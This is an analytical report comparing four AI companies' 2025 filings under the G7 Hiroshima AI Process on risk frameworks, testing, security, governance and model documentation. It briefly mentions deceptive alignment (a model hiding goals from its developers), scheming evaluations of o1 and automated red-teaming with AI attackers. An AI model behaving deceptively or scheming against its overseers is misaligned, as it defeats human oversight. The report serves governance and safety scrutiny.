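# The Hiroshima AI Process reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

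## The questionnaire and the four filings

In April 2025 the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft answered the same 39 questions about how they manage the risks of their most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft builds AI into its cloud services, Bing and LinkedIn. The questions come from the voluntary questionnaire of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an initiative on governing advanced AI that the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the questionnaire for the G7 and publishes each company's answers, known here as its filing, online.

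AI companies publish a lot about safety, but each chooses its own headings and publication dates, so comparing two companies usually means matching different kinds of documents. Here, all four companies answered identically worded questions. Three of the filings were time-stamped on the same evening and the fourth three days later, so timing explains little of the difference between them.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the questionnaire

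The G7 launched the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, describes what followed. In December 2023 the G7's digital and technology ministers adopted a policy framework, which the leaders then endorsed. It contained guiding principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed Code of Conduct for developers. The Code is a voluntary list of 11 actions. Among other things, it encourages companies to identify and reduce risks across the life of a system, report publicly, help people recognise AI-generated content and work on technical standards.

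At that stage a company could support the Code without showing anyone how it applied it. In their Trento Declaration of March 2024, the ministers committed to finding a way to monitor how companies apply the Code, with the OECD's support. The OECD (2024) announced a trial of a draft questionnaire that July. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September, including developers of advanced AI, universities and AI auditing firms. The G7 then planned to trim the text where it overlapped with other reporting schemes, have an online form designed, and create a brand that participants could display.

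The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. (The front page of the original website, the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, gives the year as 2024, which must be a slip, since the pilot had not taken place by then.) The OECD (2025) invited developers to submit their first answers by 15 April, which explains why so many filings cluster around that date. It also named 13 companies that had already pledged to file, including all four compared here.

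The four companies had also helped to shape the questions. The OECD's page *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations that sat on the task force behind the questionnaire, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google appears twice, once under its own name and once as Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. In its launch statement, the OECD added that some of the world's largest developers had been "instrumental" in the pilot. The list does not show who proposed which wording, so it is unclear whether any company softened or sharpened a question. But all four had months to see what was coming, so a thin answer from any of them is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with the question. Task force members were not obliged to file, and Meta, Mistral AI and Databricks, which were also members, did not do so in 2025.

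### What the OECD asks, and what it does not check

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has seven sections, each covering one or more of the Code's 11 actions.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
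| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Sections 1, 2 and 4, which cover risk and governance, hold 24 of the 39 questions. Two questions cover content provenance, meaning watermarks, signed metadata and other methods that show where a piece of content came from. The questions vary widely in size. A single question on information security in section 2 has five numbered parts, ranging from protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to detecting insider threats.

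Many of the questions invite a yes. The last one in section 3 is typical: "Does your organization demonstrate transparency related to advanced AI systems through any other methods?" Fourteen of the 39 open with "Does your organization", and another four open with "Is" or "Are". In 11 of these 18, the OECD adds a prompt for more, such as "If so, how?" or a request for examples. The other seven have no such prompt, so a company could answer them as worded by writing only "yes". Other questions allow for the possibility that a company does not have the practice at all. The OECD asks what mechanisms, "if any", tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all".

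The OECD expects more than a yes. According to Bogen and colleagues, organisations are supposed to explain their methods and governance structures and give concrete information about their policies. All but one of the questions have an open text field for this. The exception is a yes/no box on whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those that others share, to help identify risks. All four companies ticked yes. Google explained its answer in the free comment field at the end of the section, with details of user feedback and its reward scheme for people who report security flaws. Because all four ticked the same box, the tick alone shows almost nothing about how they differ, and any comparison has to rely on the open fields.

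There is no page limit or set format, and each organisation decides whether to report on the whole company, particular models or a mixture. Of the 24 filings that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 took the company-wide view, 10 combined company policy with material on specific models, and one concentrated on models. One company can therefore answer a question by describing a corporate process, while another answers the same question with a test result.

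The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before it publishes them, according to the late-2026 wording of the disclaimer above its list of filings. The organisations alone are responsible for accuracy. Participants may gain recognition under the HAIP brand, but the OECD adds that this does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the Code of Conduct. The closest thing to a check is a box at the end of the questionnaire, where the organisation confirms that its information is accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. A filing is good evidence of what a company was willing to say publicly, but finding out whether the company does what it describes requires other sources.

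### Dates, lengths and terms

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is stamped 6:55 pm GMT on 15 April, the day of the deadline. Anthropic's, under the same title, followed at 9:16 pm and OpenAI's at 9:25 pm. Google's is dated 18 April. Microsoft presents its filing as fulfilling voluntary commitments it had already made.

The PDF versions of the Anthropic (2025) and Google (2025) filings have a different publication date from the web versions. Both PDFs are dated 22 April at 9:01 a.m. Pacific time. Two companies are very unlikely to have filed in the same minute a week after the deadline, so the PDF date is most likely when the OECD released a batch of filings together. The web dates are a better guide to when each company finished.

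| Company | Date on the web page | Pages | Place among 24 filings by length | Its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 60 | longest | Frontier Governance Framework |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 30 | fourth longest | Preparedness Framework |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | 28 | fifth longest | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 10 | joint second shortest | Responsible Scaling Policy |

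The page counts come from Bogen and colleagues' annex, which lists every filing they studied. The 24 filings range from 9 to 60 pages, with a median between 17 and 18. The filers also varied widely, because the OECD defines an advanced AI system so broadly that almost any organisation working with AI can take part. The first round drew 18 large enterprises, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees. A preparatory school in South Korea filed 14 pages. The only filing shorter than Anthropic's came from Data Privacy and AI, a German firm in the smallest size class. Anthropic's filing is as short as one would expect from a very small participant, but Anthropic is one of the best-known AI developers in the world, so size cannot explain the length.

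The OECD first asks how the organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk. OpenAI replied with several paragraphs and a list of eight areas it pays particular attention to. Anthropic replied with one sentence, which doesn't contain the information itself but refers the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Other companies also relied on links. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the 24 filings made extensive use of links to outside sources. The length of a filing is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has disclosed overall.

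Page count is a rough measure of how much each company wrote. The PDFs reprint every question in full, so a good part of Anthropic's ten pages is the OECD's text, and the gap between Anthropic's and Microsoft's own writing is larger than the ratio of ten to sixty suggests. Layout also inflates the page count. In Google's PDF, one page holds only the title block and another only a section heading.

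A *safety framework* is a company's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. All four companies have one, listed by name in the table, and refer to it in their filings. A *system card*, or *model card*, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. *Red-teaming* means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.

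### How many organisations filed

Published totals for the first round range from 17 to 25, mostly because authors counted at different times, as the dates in the OECD's list of filings show.

Seventeen filings are dated 18 April 2025 or earlier. That matches the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which lists a first public wave of 17 organisations on 22 April. Fujitsu's filing is dated 22 April and Rakuten's 23 April, which brings the total to 19. The OECD's announcement of the first release, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, also gives a total of 19, although it lists 20 names because Rakuten appears twice. Bogen and colleagues place this release at the beginning of May. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, places it in April, which fits the dates on the PDFs better.

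TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, became the twentieth filer on 28 May. The OECD's analysis of the answers, published in September 2025, is based on those 20 filings, as the OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* confirms. Four more companies filed in October and November, bringing the total to the 24 in the Brookings study: the Danish company Milestone, then Amazon, Hitachi and the Japanese company ABEJA. Amazon was among the 13 companies that pledged at the launch to file, but it did not do so until 31 October. Infosys, the Indian technology company, was the 25th filer and the last to file that year, on 29 December.

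In two later pages, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and *Inside AI risk management* (2026), the OECD wrongly states that its 2025 analysis covered all 25 filings. Five of them did not exist when the analysis appeared. The error does not affect the four companies here, whose filings were included in every count from the first.

The OECD replaced the questionnaire with a shorter version 2.0 in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed again under the new version, with a publication date of 2 October 2026. An unnamed American entry in the OECD's list suggests that Google has too. All four companies answered the original 39 questions in their April 2025 filings.

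## Risk, testing and security: the answers and the safety frameworks behind them

The first two sections of the questionnaire have 16 questions about how a company finds and limits risks and how it protects its models from theft or attack. All four companies had a safety framework they could use to answer question 1a, on classifying AI risks, so their replies show how much of that framework each was willing to include.

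### Four answers to question 1a

Microsoft tracks three capabilities in its most advanced models: significant help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Microsoft may deploy a model with appropriate safeguards if it rates the risk low or medium. If it rates the risk high or critical, the model needs further review and mitigations before deployment. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

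Microsoft also classifies some uses as restricted, sensitive or unsupported. Restricted uses are subject to specific limits on development or deployment. Sensitive uses could affect a person's life opportunities, safety or human rights, and staff must report them to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Unsupported uses are those that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

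Google classifies risks under safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. For severe risks, it also sets capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. One set covers misuse and another deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Under question 1b, Google describes "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Testers give the model extra tools so that the result reflects what people are likely to build with it later. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

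OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI can deploy it, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. OpenAI also has an ordinary corporate process that sorts risks by type (compliance, security, reputational, operational) and scores them by likelihood and impact. In its answer to question 2h, OpenAI says it documents risks in "our risk register or GRC platform" (governance, risk and compliance), without specifying which it uses.

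Anthropic's answer is the one-sentence pointer to its Transparency Hub.

| Company | Severe capabilities named in 1a | Consequence given in 1a | Other classes of risk in 1a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | Review and mitigations before deployment; a pause if mitigation falls short | Restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses |
| Google | Misuse and deceptive alignment, without a list of fields | None | Safety, privacy, security, transparency, accountability |
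| OpenAI | Help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks | Safeguards before deployment (High) or before further development (Critical) | Enterprise risk types and a list of eight areas |
| Anthropic | None | None | None |

Microsoft and OpenAI commit to holding a model back in some circumstances. Google describes its warning system in more detail than the others, but does not say in these two sections that a warning would stop a release. None of the three companies says what test result would move a model from one level to the next, so readers cannot tell how close any model was to a threshold in April 2025.

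### Where Anthropic's pointers lead

Of the 39 answers in Anthropic's filing, 33 consist only of a reference. One of these, 7c, also has a clause about a training method, so it arguably belongs with the three answers that combine a reference with a statement (3a on model documentation, 4a on governance and 4f on sharing incident information). The remaining three contain no reference. They are a ticked box at 1d, a paragraph on staff training at 4b, and an answer at 5a on how users learn that they are talking to an AI. In sections 1 and 2, 15 of the 16 answers are only references, and the other is the "yes" at 1d.

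Almost all of them lead to the Transparency Hub, which describes the company's safety practices by theme. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the section on voluntary commitments opened with 72 promises the company had made over 16 months. Anthropic reasoned that the voluntary schemes overlap, so one overview could serve them all. Microsoft opened its filing with nearly the same reasoning, in similar words, but still wrote out its answers.

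A reader who followed the pointer at 1a would have reached a short passage headed "Risk Identification". Anthropic (2024) is an archived copy of the hub, dated 19 November 2024. The text must be somewhat later, because it mentions an economic index that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so it is probably close to what was online in April. The passage says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and that a model past one of them would pose "intolerable levels of risk" under current safeguards. Anthropic had adopted thresholds for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research and development. It also studied risks in other areas, including cybersecurity, discrimination, child safety and elections. Readers have to consult the policy itself to learn what a model would have to do to cross a threshold.

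This answers the question in about as much depth as Google did, and Anthropic could have copied it into the form. Some of Anthropic's other references are less useful. Question 2b is about how testing informs action. Anthropic refers the reader to a list of nine techniques that it "may employ", such as red-teaming and threat modelling, with no account of what happens after a bad result. The neighbouring passage on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic does not cite for 2b, at least ties capability thresholds to extra safeguards. The text cited for question 2c, on secure testing, is more useful. Anthropic required two-party controls and multifactor authentication for access to its models, and outside evaluators worked through an interface set to retain no data. Google's written answer to 2c is vaguer.

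The other three companies also link to their frameworks but summarise them first. OpenAI has one answer in these sections, 1f on outside expertise, that only refers the reader to another answer in the same filing.

### OpenAI's summary and the two versions of its framework

OpenAI's summary mixes two sources. The company dated version 2 of its Preparedness Framework 15 April 2025, the same date as its filing.

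In the original version, OpenAI (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. A "Scorecard" recorded the risk before and after mitigations. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the low and medium levels and sets safeguards for the two that remain. OpenAI can release a model at the High level once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also stopped measuring post-mitigation risk by repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, adds that the Scorecard had become the Capabilities Report.

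The rules in answer 1a come from version 2, but the sentence before them, which describes OpenAI classifying "post-mitigation risk in a scorecard", comes from the 2023 text. Answer 1b is also partly out of date. It cites the framework for chemical, biological, cybersecurity and "model autonomy" risks, although version 2 had just split model autonomy into three categories. The answer on security, by contrast, closely follows an appendix to version 2 and lists the same four security standards in the same order. The most likely explanation is that staff updated an older draft just before the deadline. The error is small, but a reader who relied on the filing would have misunderstood how OpenAI measured risk from that day on.

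The summary also leaves out some of the most important parts of the framework, none of which appear in the answers to sections 1 and 2. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so the High and Critical rules cover only very large disasters. For biological and chemical risks, a model counts as High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge lowering its safeguards, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer.

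### Testing

OpenAI gives the most concrete account of red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Over several months, they had access to versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI also names its outside assessors: the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and two independent laboratories, Apollo and METR. Apollo tested the o1 model for scheming, and METR tested its ability to act autonomously and do AI research. The report doesn't give their findings, which are in the system card. The red-teaming figures describe only effort, and GPT-4o was no longer new, since OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4.5.

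Google describes outside tests of Gemini 1.5 in a similar way. The groups, which included domain experts and a government body, designed their own methods. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week, testing the model by hand or building automated tests. Google does not say who the groups were, what subject they tested or what they found, so its account is harder to check than OpenAI's.

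Microsoft explains its method best. Its automated measurement pipeline has three parts:

- the model or product under test
- an AI model that plays a hostile user and tries to draw out harmful content
- an AI model that judges each exchange, following instructions from human experts

Staff compare the judge's labels with human labels, adjust the instructions where the labels differ, and then calculate risk metrics. In 2024 Microsoft extended the pipeline to election-critical information and to the reproduction of protected material such as song lyrics and code. It also covered audio by transcribing it first, which presumably misses harm conveyed by tone of voice. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the AI judge agrees with people, which readers would need to decide how far to trust the results.

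Asked about the caveats to its metrics, Microsoft writes that scientifically valid ways of evaluating generative AI "are nascent and rapidly evolving", and that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. OpenAI makes the milder admission that some risks are hard to quantify, and says it relies on expert judgement for this reason. These caveats matter for the safety frameworks because a promise to pause at a certain level of risk is only as reliable as the test that detects that level.

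Question 2b, on how test results lead to action, got the weakest set of answers. OpenAI gives the most detail, saying that findings can lead it to retrain a model, refine the model's instructions, add product safeguards or delay deployment. Google mostly repeats that it tests rigorously. Microsoft's filing is long, but its answer to this question is thin and reuses several sentences word for word from its answer to 1b.

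### Security, data and copyright

Question 2g covers information security in five parts. Protecting model weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Microsoft answered the five parts one by one. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, applies stricter controls to highly capable models, and gives staff access only when they need it and for a limited time. It reviews its security standards at least once a year. It has a Digital Security and Resilience Insider Threat Team, and its red teams begin every exercise by assuming that the attacker already has inside access. OpenAI restricts unreleased weights to people whose roles require them, cites cryptographic protections and real-time monitoring, and has a dedicated insider threat team and an outside audit at least once a year. Google keeps its models on its own infrastructure under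 central security teams, with round-the-clock monitoring and a team for insider threat and abuse. It describes its security reviews as "routine" but gives no interval.

Anthropic's answer at 2g links to a passage titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". In the archived copy, the passage lists six practices, including outside assessments, threat modelling and supply chain checks. Despite its title, it does not describe an insider threat programme, and it does not mention model weights. The OECD's question on insider threats needs only a yes or a no, and the passage contains neither. Anthropic may still have had such a programme, but an answer by reference can leave a question unanswered even when the link works, in this case because Anthropic did not write the passage for the OECD's question.

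The companies' answers on copyright differ more in attitude than in technique. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google say they respect robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may collect. OpenAI also filters out sites it has identified as hosting pirated content, removes duplicate text so that models memorise less, and blocks some outputs. Microsoft offers to defend business customers against infringement claims if they keep its guardrails on. It also argues that copyright law gives rightsholders no basis for preventing AI training on works that are publicly available or otherwise lawfully accessed. Google's answer is the shortest of the three and centres on the opt-out for websites. Anthropic points to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the few fixed documents among its references.

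On data quality, OpenAI makes the debatable claim that most effective mitigation happens after initial training, because filtering the data cannot catch harms that depend on context. Google labels part of its training data for toxicity, which it says makes later safety training easier. Microsoft's product teams "may be required" to assess whether a data set is suitable and inclusive, depending on the product.

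### How the cited documents have changed

Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have revised their safety frameworks since April 2025, and OpenAI has published a second document alongside its framework. These changes most affect the filing that relies most on links.

The August 2025 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub had the same two capability thresholds as before (Anthropic, 2025). By July 2026, it listed thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in key fields. At least five of the section titles cited in the filing had changed, including "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", which became "Cybersecurity Safeguards". Anthropic has also added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of model weights. It published the framework in December 2025 to meet a new Californian law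 and other rules.

Anthropic's privacy answer, at 2f, is still dated April 2025, but the passage on personal data that it refers readers to has changed. In the archived copy, the company says that by default it does not train its models on what users submit, including users of the free service. In the July 2026 version, it says instead that customers can opt out of training.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the Responsible Scaling Policy also changed in substance in February 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it did not lower any existing mitigation. In exchange it introduced Risk Reports, which assess a model's overall risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". GovAI first reacted badly because it thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more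 likely. On closer reading it became more positive, because the new documents add transparency, but it noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Microsoft made its promise to pause in the filing itself, where anyone can hold the company to it, while Anthropic made its promise in a policy two links away from its filing and has since replaced that policy.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same name as Microsoft's framework. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Harmful manipulation is closely related to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed in 2025, and the company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI (2026) says the document describes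 how the company meets Californian and European rules, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Under the rule in OpenAI's 2025 filing, a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards before further development. OpenAI tightened its security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, but continued other work on the model. Whether that satisfies the rule depends on whether the new controls were sufficient, which OpenAI judged for itself. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the Critical threshold.

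In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk.

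Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 and added risk areas to the three in its filing. Google had cited version 2.0 of its framework, and published a third version in September 2025 that added harmful manipulation as a risk.

Anthropic's links take readers to current information, while the summaries from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have aged. But each filing covers the second quarter of 2025, and a fixed record of that period is useful for later comparison. Readers can still compare OpenAI's 2025 rule on Critical models with what the company did in 2026, using only the filing and the later announcements. To do the same for Anthropic, they have to find the archived hub and the right version of the policy, and the filing gives no date for either.

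## Governance, transparency and research: the answers and the public record

Whether a company keeps a promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on the people who make that decision. Question 4a asks how a company has built AI risk management into its governance. The other 22 questions in sections 3 to 7 cover incidents, public documentation, content provenance, research and social benefits. Some of these answers describe things a company does in public, so outsiders can check them in a way they cannot check an account of internal security.

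### Who reviews a release

OpenAI describes three layers of review. Before a frontier model deployment or another significant launch, a group of senior leaders from across the company reviews the safety tests and mitigations and makes recommendations to management. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's risk decisions. "In certain circumstances", a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft also reviews the launch. OpenAI does not say what those circumstances are or whether the joint board can block a release.

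Microsoft's 60-page report never mentions the Deployment Safety Board. Even its case study of Copilot Voice, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, describes only Microsoft's own review, which included red-teaming by internal and external teams. The board may still have been active. OpenAI's report mentions the board but does not describe what it does.

Microsoft says much more about its structure, mostly under question 4b, which is about staff training. A Responsible AI Council, led by President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. Its members include the vice-presidents responsible for compliance in their divisions. Above the council, a committee of the board of directors receives regular progress reports.

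Microsoft's staff must report sensitive uses to the company's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies programme for review. Staff submitted 396 cases in 2024, 77% of them related to generative AI. Microsoft sensibly says it does not treat a rising number of cases as a success in itself. But it does not report how many cases ended in a refusal or a major redesign, which would be a better measure of the programme's influence.

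One case was Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report. The review identified the main risk as drafts that do not match the radiologist's findings. The product team measured several kinds of mismatch, such as an invented finding or a missing location, kept the feature off by default and required a radiologist to sign off every draft. A private trial covered 40,000 reports by more than 100 radiologists. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Those figures show that radiologists found the tool useful, but a busy radiologist can accept a wrong draft. Microsoft does not report how often the mismatches occurred.

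More than 540 Microsoft employees work on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Microsoft also reports that 99% of all employees had completed its company-wide ethics course by 22 January 2025. Responsible AI is only one part of that course, so the figure is weak evidence of how well engineers know the AI rules.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities and gives feedback during development. It later reviews the results of further tests. Its decisions "inform releases", which leaves unclear whether the council can stop a release. Google does not say who sits on the council or who oversees it.

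Anthropic does not name a review body. It cites its status as a public benefit corporation, which it says aligns its governance with its mission, and refers the reader to its Responsible Scaling Policy for the rest. That status indicates the company's purpose but not who approves a model. Its answer on training is more informative. All staff learn about the policy when they join, hear updates at company-wide meetings, and take security and privacy training every year. OpenAI similarly describes training for new staff, annual refreshers and guidance for particular roles.

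Question 4a also asks when the company updates its policies, but none of the four companies gives a specific trigger. Microsoft comes closest by describing changes it made in 2024 to prepare for the European Union's AI Act.

On international standards (4h), Google and Microsoft both have certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Google's covers Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace, while Microsoft's, obtained in early 2025, covers two Copilot products. OpenAI was still reviewing the standard, and Anthropic refers readers to its online Trust Center. Certification means that an outside auditor has examined the company's management process, not that the auditor has tested whether a particular model is safe.

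### What the companies report about incidents

Question 4d is whether and how a company documents the steps it takes to address reported incidents. The four companies' answers differ in kind as well as length.

Microsoft says its staff review each incident afterward and sort the repairs by severity into short-, medium- and long-term work. A dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are finished, while long-term ones go into the normal engineering schedule. If Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens parallel cases for other services that use similar models.

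Microsoft reports that no "incident-level events" in 2024 came from AI malfunctions or from problems during benign use. Every incident involved someone trying to get around security measures or misuse a Microsoft product. This is the most substantive statement about incidents in any of the four filings, but it is hard to interpret. Microsoft does not say how many incidents there were or how serious an event must be to count as one. It also presents the finding as a lesson from handling security incidents. Because a process designed to catch attackers will mostly find them, the count might have left out other cases, such as a chatbot giving an ordinary user harmful advice.

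OpenAI lists investigation logs, root-cause reviews, notes on lessons learned, and records kept for audits. Google refers to its "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities", a phrase it also uses in section 1, and to central records of where its models and data come from. It answers yes but barely addresses how it documents its response to incidents. Anthropic refers to the section of its Transparency Hub on monitoring after deployment.

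Questions 4e and 4f concern information sharing. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all cite an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Google and Anthropic describe the agreement in almost identical words. OpenAI mentions the forum elsewhere in its filing but does not mention the agreement. None of the companies gives an example of something it has shared or learned through the agreement.

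The evidence of what the companies share publicly is better. Microsoft describes a lawsuit against a group that used stolen customer credentials to break into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold access. In February 2025 it named four of the main developers in an amended complaint, and a court order allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. OpenAI links to five reports on influence operations and other malicious uses that it had disrupted.

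### System cards and training data

Question 3a asks whether a company publishes clear documentation of what its systems can do, where they fail and how it has tested them. It also asks how often the company updates those documents and how they reflect new releases. All four companies publish some form of system card or model card, but they differ in how firmly they commit to a schedule.

| Company | What it says it publishes | When |
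|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model or system cards, or addendums | With each model release |
| Microsoft | Model cards for models it trains and deploys | When it releases or significantly updates a model |
| OpenAI | System cards for frontier models and other significant launches | "Typically", if a release advances the frontier or brings new risks |
| Google | Model cards and technical reports | "Regularly" |

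Anthropic's commitment to publish cards for new models is the easiest to test, since anyone can see whether a new model has one. Anthropic also claims that its public documents include everything on the OECD's list, from red-teaming results to effects on society. It does not say which document covers which item, so checking the claim would take some work.

Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes that describe the abilities, limits and intended uses of its platform services. It has published 40 since 2019. In May 2024, for example, it updated the note for its Azure OpenAI Service to cover GPT-4o.

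The answers on training data, at 3d, are all thin. OpenAI gives only high-level information because it weighs the value of disclosure against the need to protect its trade secrets. Microsoft also calls its information high-level, but gives no reason. Google refers readers to its model cards and technical reports, and Anthropic refers them to its Transparency Hub. The OECD also asks how companies source data labelling and enrichment, work that people often do. None of the four answers addresses this.

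### GPT-4.1: a launch without a system card

OpenAI's commitment was tested immediately. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, recorded that OpenAI released three new models on 14 April, the day before it filed its report. OpenAI published no system card for them. In a TechCrunch report from 15 April, the opening of which AllSides (2025) reproduces, an OpenAI spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, give the reason more fully, adding that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

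The benchmark results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* partly support this. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, far behind the older reasoning models o1 (74.3%) and o3-mini (87.3%). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, it scored 54.6%, ahead of o1 (41.0%) and o3-mini (49.3%). That was the highest score in OpenAI's own comparison on launch day, two days before the company released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April.

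The missing card seems to contradict one sentence in the filing but not another. OpenAI first writes that it publishes cards for "our frontier models and other significant launches". GPT-4.1 seems to qualify, since OpenAI called it "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI". The company then narrows this to what it "typically" does for releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. That wording allows it to leave out GPT-4.1, so the missing card does not break a firm promise. But OpenAI decides for itself which launches count, and it did not mention GPT-4.1 in the filing, which it submitted a day after the model's release.

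As Kahn and Nolan point out, OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and found some risks below the level at which it would withhold the model. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a system card outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed that level. By contrast, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three tracked categories. On 14 May, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub with some test results for GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI described the hub's results as a subset of its safety evaluations.

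### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late model card

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted this with several of Google's pledges, including the HAIP Code of Conduct, which commits developers to report publicly on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of their advanced systems. Google DeepMind first said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but there was still no model card a week later.

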